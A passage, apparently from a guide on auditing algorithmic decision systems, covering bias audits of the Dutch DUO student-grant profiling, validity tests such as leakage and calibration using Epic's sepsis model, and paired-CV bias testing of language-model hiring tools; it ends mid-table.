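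In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO had a migration background. The education minister commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate, and DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. According to Erasmus Magazine, DUO had not recorded students' origins because of the GDPR, and until then people had inferred their origins largely from surnames. PwC compared migration statistics by postcode but could not establish with certainty whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

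Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied the missing data by matching DUO's records to the countries where students and their parents were born. It released only group totals, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never saw an individual's origin. Students counted as having a non-European migration background if they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants counted as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them.

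### From risk score to home visit

The results are in Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a supplement to its first report, "Preventing Prejudice". It covers nearly 300,000 students who received the grant in 2014 or 2019. The main figures are for 2014, when university students were still eligible:

| Stage, 2014 | Students | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
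| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

(Another part of the addendum implies about 3,180 selected students, but the share with a non-European background is still about 63%.)

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check. They were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse.

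The rule did not use origin, but education and distance acted as proxies because they carried information about it. In 2014, 63% of students on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. Age had the opposite effect, because students with a non-European background tended to be older and the rule gave older students fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effect of education and distance.

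Manual selection added more to the disparity than the score did. Among students the rule had already rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that the work instructions, such as an exemption for student houses, might be responsible, but it did not investigate the cause. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports PwC's finding that staff were known by 2010 to pick mainly vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". An auditor investigating that habit would want to know how a name sounds to the official, which birth records do not show.

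The evidence against the score is weaker for 2019. That year, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, partly because many had parents with no known address and so were rated "unknown". They were still 3.6 times as likely to be selected by hand.

The 2014 figures imply that inspectors found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to others. This gap may not reflect a real difference in misuse, because the auditors could not check the visits for bias and DUO's random samples were too small to show how often each group misused the grant. The 86.3% also partly reflects who was checked, since visits could not uncover misuse by students who were never visited. Even a real difference in misuse would not have justified the rule on its own. EU law allows a neutral practice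 that disadvantages a group only if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

### Searching for clusters without group data

Holstege and colleagues later tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the official statistics. Their method, called unsupervised bias detection, looks for groups of similar people who get unusually bad results. They gave it each student's education, age, distance from parents and whether the rule rated the student high risk. The software then followed these steps:

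1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the ratings vary most, and split it into two clusters of students with similar characteristics.
3. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has a high-risk share no lower than the original cluster's.
4. Repeat until no acceptable split remains.

The researchers held back 20% of the data to test the clusters and corrected for multiple comparisons. These steps matter because the software looks for clusters that differ. In simulations without bias, it still found differences in the data used to form the clusters, but they disappeared in the held-back data.

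For the 214,599 students in 2014 with a known risk rating, it found three clusters:

| Typical students | Number | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The researchers added the last column afterwards, using official statistics, to check the clusters. They had no data on individuals' origins, so they estimated each share from the known shares for every combination of education, age and distance.

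The software pointed to the right students, but the test was fairly easy because it used the same three characteristics as DUO's rule. Anyone who read the rule could have predicted that vocational students near their parents would score high. Without the official statistics, an auditor would still not have known that so many of these students had a non-European background. The test also covered only the score, not the hand selection, where the disparity was larger. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. For the hiring tool, a cluster of rejected applicants with career gaps would be a reason to find out how many are women.

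### The government's response

The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the risk profiling in 2023 and had DUO choose students at random. Random checks are less targeted, but a large enough sample would show how often each group misuses the grant, which the old data could not. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and again in May after the official statistics came out.

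Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that a Dutch court later ruled, in October 2024, that evidence obtained through a process that indirectly discriminates is invalid. The next month, the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) calls the profiling both racial and socio-economic discrimination. The socio-economic charge does not depend on proxies, because the rule openly gave vocational students higher scores. Amnesty also discusses plans to reintroduce risk profiling. A Dutch state commission has since advised against any data-driven profiling in public services, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. If DUO reintroduces profiling, it should arrange regular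 checks with Statistics Netherlands before issuing any scores, because the old rule ran for more than a decade before anyone measured its effect by origin.

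## Testing whether the results are valid

Apart from its effect on particular groups, DUO had little evidence that its rule could find students who misused the grant. An auditor who wants to know whether a system's results mean what people take them to mean can work through six tests:

1. Check that the model predicts the thing its users care about.
2. Reproduce the reported result.
3. Look for leakage.
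4. Test the system on the people it will be used on.
5. Compare the predicted probabilities with what happened.
6. Compare decisions made with the system with those from a simple rule or current practice.

Running the tests in this order saves work, because a model that predicts the wrong thing can pass the next four tests and still mislead everyone who relies on it.

### Is it predicting the right thing?

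To check construct validity, the auditor writes down what the seller says the score measures and what the label records, then looks for ways the two could differ. The hiring tool's seller says the score measures "suitability for the job", while the label records whether the applicant was hired.

The auditor then needs evidence from outside the training data. If the score measures suitability, it should rise with other measures of suitability, such as supervisors' ratings, and have little connection with things the job doesn't require, such as the length of the CV. Suppose 100 applicants each handle a few mock customer calls as a work test. If those the tool scored above 60 pass no more often than those it scored below, the tool does not measure ability to do the job, even if it predicts the recruiters' choices well.

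The best-known failure of this kind involved an algorithm used in the US to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its use at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was one of a class of commercial tools that, by industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied to about 200 million people a year in the United States. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and the hospital treated the prediction as a measure of need. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

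The algorithm did not use race as an input. Obermeyer and colleagues compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black and white patients.

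An auditor who compared the algorithm's predictions only with costs would have passed it. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so a given score meant roughly the same cost for both groups.

To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The simulation's figure is higher partly because it used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

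Human review barely raised the share of Black patients in the programme. Enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to the scores, yet 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random at each score level.

The manufacturer later confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure (84% according to HealthExec).

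Even when everyone agrees on the condition to predict, its definition can change the result. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was made by Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to hospitals. They measured how well it ranks patients using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

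On the same 198,494 hospital visits, a sepsis model's AUROC was 0.94 under the definition of sepsis used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most researchers use, and 0.85 under one used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. A vendor who saw these results first could pick the definition that gave the best one, so the auditor should choose the definition before the test.

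### Can someone else get the same result?

Under GAO's framework, performance metrics should be "precise, consistent, and reproducible". In the narrowest sense, a result is reproducible if the same code and data produce the same number. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also require that the analysis be correct, because code that contains a mistake will repeat it every time it runs.

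Suppose the hiring tool's vendor trained five copies of the model that differed only in their random starting values. On the test data, the copies missed 25%, 29%, 30%, 31% and 33% of the people the recruiters had hired. The vendor kept the first copy and reported 25%. An auditor who reruns the code will get 25% again, but that figure is probably too low because the vendor used the test data to choose the copy. The average of about 30% is a safer estimate of the model's miss rate on new applicants.

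The auditor needs the final model, the test records, the code, the software versions and a list of every test the vendor ran. Ideally, the auditor recalculates the result from the individual scores and outcomes with newly written code. If the new figure differs from the vendor's, the cause may be harmless, such as rounding, or the vendor's code may have left out a group of applicants.

### Looking for leakage

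A single field, such as the date of the reference check, can make a useless model look accurate in testing. Suppose the test data covers 1,000 applicants, and recruiters entered a date for 190 of the 200 they hired and 10 of the 800 they turned down. A model that shortlists anyone with a date matches the recruiters' decisions in 980 cases, an accuracy of 98%. But it shortlists no new applicants, because the field is still blank when they apply.

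Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. The examples here apply them to the hiring tool:

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test data | The vendor tests the model on its training records | Compare the record numbers in the two sets |
| Training and test data prepared together | The vendor fills in blanks with an average taken from all 10,000 records | Read the order of steps in the code |
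| Variables chosen with the test data | The vendor keeps the questions that best predicted hiring in all 10,000 records | Find out which records the vendor used to choose |
| Duplicates | The same application is in both sets | Search for exact and near matches |
| Variables the model should not have | The date of the reference check | Ask when staff fill in each field |
| Testing on the past | The vendor trains on 2025 applications and tests on 2023 ones | Compare the dates |
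| Related records | One person's two applications are in different sets | Keep each person's records in one set |
| Unrepresentative test data | The vendor leaves out borderline applicants | Compare the test records with all applicants |

Some of these are textbook errors that an auditor can find by reading the code, but finding others requires knowledge of the field. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study that predicted high blood pressure using blood pressure drugs as an input.

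They also found 22 reviews, across 17 fields, in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field. Leakage was a problem in every field, affecting 294 papers in total. That total is a minimum, and it does not show how common leakage is, because they searched for reviews that had found errors. Most of the reviewers also read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. One review of legal research found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

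Kapoor and Narayanan then examined research on predicting civil wars, in which complex models seemed far better than logistic regression, a simpler, decades-old statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. In one, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

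Nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers, so an auditor who receives only a vendor's written test report is unlikely to find leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan offer a 21-question form in which developers justify their claim that a model has no leakage. A vendor can fill it in dishonestly or carelessly, but the auditor can use the answers to decide what to check in the code.

In hospitals, leakage often comes from staff actions. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, although doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version for this problem by keeping only the predictions made before staff had acted. Under the main research definition, removing predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Removing those made after the first order for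 lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The model still ranked patients better than chance, but part of its apparent accuracy came from patients doctors were already worried about.

### Does performance hold elsewhere?

External validation means testing a model on people from places or periods that its developer did not use. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

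Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

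The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures combines the effects of a new hospital, a different definition of sepsis and stricter timing. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician acted. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical use.

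Later work shows that a model's performance also depends on the hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled three studies of Epic's first sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in the same network. Epic's models for hospital readmission and end-of-life care also performed worse than the company had reported. Its model for detecting deteriorating patients performed almost as well as reported, with a pooled AUROC of 0.79 compared with Epic's 0.80.

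Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Unlike the first, it lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at every site. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

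The same test also shows why one good average is not enough for a hospital that is about to use the model. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Site | Threshold needed | AUROC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
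| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The call-centre company faces the same risk if it adopts a threshold that worked for another of the vendor's customers.

An auditor should also check who was left out of the test. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model, but a hospital deciding how much to rely on it needs the lower figure.

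### Are the probabilities right?

A model can rank people well and still give misleading probabilities. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk. To check calibration, the auditor groups people with similar scores and compares the average prediction with the share who had the outcome. Suppose the vendor says that the hiring tool's score is the percentage chance that recruiters would hire the applicant. The 1,000 test applicants give this result:

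| Score | Applicants | Average score | Recruiters hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 | 120 | 85 | 100 (83%) |
| 60 to 74 | 130 | 67 | 50 (38%) |
| Below 60 | 750 | 25 | 50 (7%) |

The ranking is sound, because the share hired rises with the score. The top scores are close to the actual percentages hired, but the others are far too high. A recruiter who sees a 67 may think the applicant is a likely hire when the chance is well under half. The vendor can often correct this by converting scores into the observed percentages hired, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

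The expected calibration error summarises the table in one number. It is the average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of people in each group:

error = Σ (people in group ÷ all people) × |share predicted − share observed|

Here it is 0.12 × 0.02 + 0.13 × 0.29 + 0.75 × 0.18, or about 0.18.

A low error can mislead when the outcome is rare. Dutta and colleagues report an error of 0.05 under the main research definition of sepsis, which 2.9% of patients met. A model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have an error of only 0.03. The auditor should therefore look at the groups near the threshold, where the probabilities affect decisions.

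Calibration also depends on the target. The health algorithm's predictions were well calibrated for cost and badly calibrated for illness.

### Is it better than a simple rule?

Suppose a benefits agency receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. Software that never flags anything is right about the 950 honest claims, so it is 95% accurate and completely useless. The agency could also use a simple rule, such as flagging claims with a recently opened bank account, or buy an AI tool:

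| | Never flags anything | Simple rule | AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims found | 0 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Honest claims flagged | 0 of 950 | 60 of 950 | 100 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% | 89% |

The AI tool finds the most fraud but has the lowest accuracy. Compared with the simple rule, it finds five more fraudulent claims and flags 40 more honest ones, or eight for each extra fraud. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many needless checks the agency would accept to find one more fraud. If that number is *w*, then

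net benefit = fraudulent claims found − (honest claims flagged ÷ *w*)

When *w* is 9, the tool scores 28.9 and the rule 28.3, so there is little reason to pay for the tool. When *w* is 4, the rule scores 20 and the tool 15. Decision curve analysis, which Dutta and colleagues used for the sepsis model, repeats this calculation over a range of values. The auditor should ask the agency for its value of *w* before showing it the results.

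Current practice is often a harder standard to beat. In the 2021 Michigan test, the sepsis model identified 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183, whose treatment was late, were only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective in 2024/25 as a random control group. Staff judged both the flagged cases and the control cases. This is useful evidence that the model does better than chance, but an auditor would want to know whether staff could tell which cases the model had flagged, since that could influence their judgement.

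Beating random selection also doesn't show that the model is worth its cost. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* puts the returns at no more than about £1.6 million a year and reports that the cost of building and running the model is unknown. DWP also credits its wider controls with preventing a much larger amount of fraud. The model affects claimants too, since DWP says that approved requests it had flagged as high risk took a median of one day longer to pay than those approved automatically.

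The strongest test measures what happens when people use the system. The call-centre company could randomly divide its applications, show recruiters the tool's scores for one half only, and compare how many of those chosen from each half pass the work test. Recruiters may ignore the scores or follow them too closely, so good predictions do not guarantee a good result. Wong and colleagues say their study was not designed to show whether the sepsis model saves lives.

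### When outcomes are known only for the people selected

A bank learns whether people repay their loans only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether defendants reoffend before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a test on the available records therefore measures the model's errors only among people who were given a loan or released.

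Records that show outcomes only for the people a model accepted can make a bad model look good. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example where every model under consideration accepts only one type of person, and everyone of that type succeeds. The developer never sees how anyone else would have done, so the results always favour the most extreme version of the model.

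Suppose the call-centre company gives the work test to all 250 applicants on the tool's shortlist, and 150 pass. The auditor can conclude that 60% of the shortlist are able to do the job. The auditor can also compare men's and women's selection rates, which don't depend on the test results. But the test results don't show how many good applicants the tool missed. Anywhere from none to all of the 750 people it rejected could have passed, so the miss rate, the share of good applicants the tool rejected, is between 0% and 83% (750 ÷ 900).

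A random sample of the rejected applicants narrows this range. If the company invites 50 of the 750 to take the work test and five pass, it can estimate that 10% of the rejected applicants, or 75 people, are suitable. By that estimate, the tool missed 75 of 225 suitable applicants, or about 33%. The 95% interval for the sample gives a miss rate between about 18% and 52%. This range is still wide, but even at the low end the tool misses a substantial number of suitable applicants. DWP's control group serves a similar purpose, because it includes claims that the model would not have flagged.

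Sometimes a random sample would be unethical or too expensive, and the auditor has to use weaker evidence:

- **Differences between decision-makers.** If the company assigns applications to recruiters at random, the lenient recruiters' choices show how some of the people whom strict recruiters reject would have done.
- **Expert judgement.** *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients, some of whose chances of recovery remain unknown because of decisions about their treatment. The researchers used recorded outcomes where these were certain and experts' estimates for the other patients.
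- **A second model that predicts the missing outcomes.** *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this method for measuring bias and shows that the second model's errors can distort the result. If the second model learned only from accepted people, it may be least reliable for those whom the company always rejects.

The sepsis studies have a similar problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Their count therefore leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated, who are the people an alert could help most. An audit report should state that the model caught 60% of the cases that staff eventually treated, and that the share of all sepsis cases it catches is unknown.

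## Auditing systems built on language models

The sepsis model predicts one condition, so researchers could check its alerts against patients' records. Many newer systems instead rely on a general-purpose language model, which other customers may use to write emails and computer code. Suppose the hiring tool's vendor replaces the model it trained on 10,000 old applications with a language model. The tool now sends each CV to the language model with a prompt, a set of written instructions, in which the vendor asks whether to interview the applicant.

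A vendor that builds its system on another company's language model has no training records to give an auditor, and the model's developer rarely discloses its own. The output may be free text, which someone has to convert into a result before it can be counted. The system can give a different answer when it receives the same CV a second time, and a small change to the prompt can alter many answers at once.

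The developer can also change or withdraw the model. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on CVs, but its follow-up experiment covered only four because GPT-3.5 had been retired. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

### A test procedure

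1. **Fix the use and the version.** Record the dated version of the model, the full prompt, the settings and any documents the system adds to the prompt. A result for "GPT" or "Claude" in general means little.
2. **Build realistic cases.** Use the company's own applications, job advertisements and prompt, with the same limit on interviews that recruiters face.
3. **Change only the group signal.** Make copies of each CV that differ in the name and nothing else. Use many names for each group, because a name can also suggest age, income or nationality.
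4. **Repeat the runs.** Send identical prompts more than once to measure how much the answers vary by themselves. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but setting it to zero doesn't always remove it.
5. **Check the grader.** If a script or a second language model scores the answers, compare its scores with people's.
6. **Report the uncertainty.** Give the number of cases, the interval around each gap and the number of answers nobody could score.

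An automated grader needs to be checked against human judgments separately for each group. Suppose people read 100 of the tool's summaries about women and 100 about men, and judge 60 in each set favourable. If the grader marks 50 of the summaries about women and 58 of those about men as favourable, it has created a gap of eight percentage points that is not in the summaries. Removing names and pronouns before grading reduces this risk.

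### Analysing paired CVs

The auditor takes 400 of the call-centre company's applications and makes two copies of each, one with a woman's name and one with a man's. The tool answers "interview" or "reject" for all 800:

| | Woman's name: interview | Woman's name: reject |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name: interview | 150 | 36 |
| Man's name: reject | 16 | 198 |

The tool would interview 186 of the men (46.5%) and 166 of the women (41.5%). The impact ratio is 0.89, which passes the four-fifths rule. But that rule is too lenient here, because the CVs are identical and no difference in qualifications could explain the gap.

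Only the 52 pairs with different answers help to show which group the tool favours. If the name made no difference, about half of them should favour each sex, but 36 favour the man and 16 the woman. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired answers, calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

where b and c are the two counts. Here it is 19² ÷ 52, or 6.9, and chance alone would produce a value this high less than 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap is

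(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

With 400 pairs, it runs from 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. An auditor who treated the men and women as two unrelated groups would get a probability of about 15% and probably miss the effect.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had made four pairs from each of 100 applications, the answers within an application would tend to agree, and the test would overstate the evidence. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had four pairs for each job posting. They averaged the differences within each posting and checked that the averages gave the same conclusion.

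To estimate how many of the 52 changes are noise, the auditor can send the men's versions again, unchanged. Suppose 20 of the 400 answers change. That is 5%, compared with 13% when the name was changed, so the name has some effect beyond the noise. With several runs per CV, the auditor can compare the share of "interview" answers for each name.

A paired test cannot find every kind of bias. If the tool marks down career gaps, both copies of a CV with a gap lose the same points, and the test shows no difference between the sexes. The auditor still needs to compare selection rates among real applicants.

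### Hiring experiments from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have run many such tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models which candidates to interview. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) had models score candidates in a Japanese setting. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that one model writes for another model or a recruiter.

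| Study | Models | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | 8 | 111 CVs for IT jobs, in many prompts | Interview rates up to 12 points higher for Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues, race | 14 | 24,024 pairs per model | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points; newer models favoured Black names by up to 3.0 points or showed no clear gap |
| Gao and colleagues, sex | 13 | 48,048 pairs per model | GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points; newer models favoured women by up to 5.8 points or showed no clear gap |
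| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | 5 | 2,976 pairs | Women scored 0.16 points higher, a small effect |
| Keita and colleagues | 5 | 2,484 CVs, 12 versions each | Salary estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher for male versions |
| Nghiem and colleagues | 4 | 982,656 summaries | Little difference on average, but names changed some individual ratings |

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across the models it tested, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. LLaMA 13B was up to three times as likely to hire women when given a prompt intended to reduce bias.

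Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between model generations. The evidence for the newer models is broad, but the evidence for the older generation comes from a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

### Bias that appears with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks started with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. Four openly available models showed racial gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture, taken from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral's model rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the prompt still told it not to discriminate.

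GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text when they could answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models wrote down their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Deleting the diversity-related passages from Meta's text made little difference.

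The simple prompts may hide a preference partly because a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently. Mistral's model accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompts and 40% with the realistic ones.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. In one example, the model accepted a Black woman for her long experience and leadership, but rejected a white man with the same CV partly because he lacked experience at modern technology companies. An auditor should therefore compare decisions across pairs of otherwise identical CVs rather than rely on the explanations.

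These experiments used only IT jobs and lacked detailed job descriptions. They are good evidence that a finding of no bias with a simple prompt may not hold for the prompt a company uses, but they don't show which group another company's tool will favor.

### Why the direction differs

The studies measure different things. DeepSeek's models favoured women in the interview decisions studied by Gao and colleagues and in the scores from the Japanese experiment, but gave male versions higher salaries in the test by Keita and colleagues. A model could rate a woman as the better candidate and still estimate a lower salary for her, perhaps because women in its training data earned less.

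The two studies also signal sex in different ways. Gao and colleagues changed only names, while Keita and colleagues also changed titles, pronouns and descriptions, so that a woman might be a "people manager" and a man a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues later used 300 of the CVs to test the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns. When acting as an ordinary recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries about 1% higher for the male-style descriptions, but the name, title and pronouns had no clear effect. For DeepSeek, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 59% of the gap.

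The role assigned in the prompt also affects the results. When the prompt assigned the role of a senior personnel expert trained in fairness, DeepSeek's name effect fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and was no longer statistically significant, while Llama's rose from 1.3% to 2.0%.

Because of these differences, nobody can infer from published experiments which way the call-centre company's tool is biased. The auditor has to test the tool's own model and prompt on the decision the tool makes.

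### When neither group wins

A tool can treat individuals arbitrarily without favouring either sex. If the 52 changed answers in the paired test had split evenly, with 26 favouring each sex, the impact ratio would be 1, but changing the name would still have changed the result for 52 of the 400 applications.

Nghiem and colleagues found this pattern in summaries. They had language models write three factual sentences about each candidate and one on how well the candidate suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the last one sometimes did. Language models then rated the candidates from either the original CV or that last sentence alone. When GPT-4o-mini did the rating, scores for the same candidate under eight different names differed by at least two points out of ten in 5% of cases based on the CV and 14% based on the sentence. The share was 6% when the ratings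 were based on the whole summary, so including the facts removed most of the extra variation. Ratings based on the original CV consistently favoured some groups over others, but those based on the last sentence alone did not.

Depending on the model and measure, between 72% and 88% of the summaries that changed sharply when the name changed also changed sharply when the researchers repeated the same prompt. A company can therefore find many of its fragile cases without knowing anyone's sex or ethnicity, by running each application twice and sending those with different results to a recruiter.

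### When a benchmark score is evidence

When asked about quality, vendors often cite a benchmark score, which is the model's result on a fixed set of questions. The score is valid evidence of an ability only if doing well on those questions requires that ability. A high score on a law exam, for example, is weak evidence that a model can choose call-centre staff.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks included a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half offered evidence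 that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These shares are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper.

The review makes eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks, which an auditor can turn into questions about a vendor's score:

- Does the benchmark define the ability precisely?
- Does it measure only that ability, or also something else, such as following a strict answer format?
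- Do the questions represent the tasks in real use?
- If it reuses old questions, has anyone examined their faults?
- Could the model have seen the questions in training?
- How uncertain is the score?
- What kinds of mistakes does the model make?
- What evidence connects the score with the claim?

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning". Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some models were trained on the original questions.

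Another check is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several benchmarks measure mathematical ability, their scores should rise and fall together, and the pattern should also distinguish that ability from others. Agreement alone isn't enough to show that the benchmarks are valid, since they could share the same fault.

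### Five ways a benchmark audit fails

Some auditors test a benchmark by editing its questions. The score should stay the same when they change the layout or wording, and in many benchmarks it should move when they change the substance. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this with two small models and five safety benchmarks, and found five kinds of error in their own work. None was visible in the final figures. The same errors can spoil a paired-CV test:

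| Failure | What happened in their audit | The same error with paired CVs |
|---|---|---|
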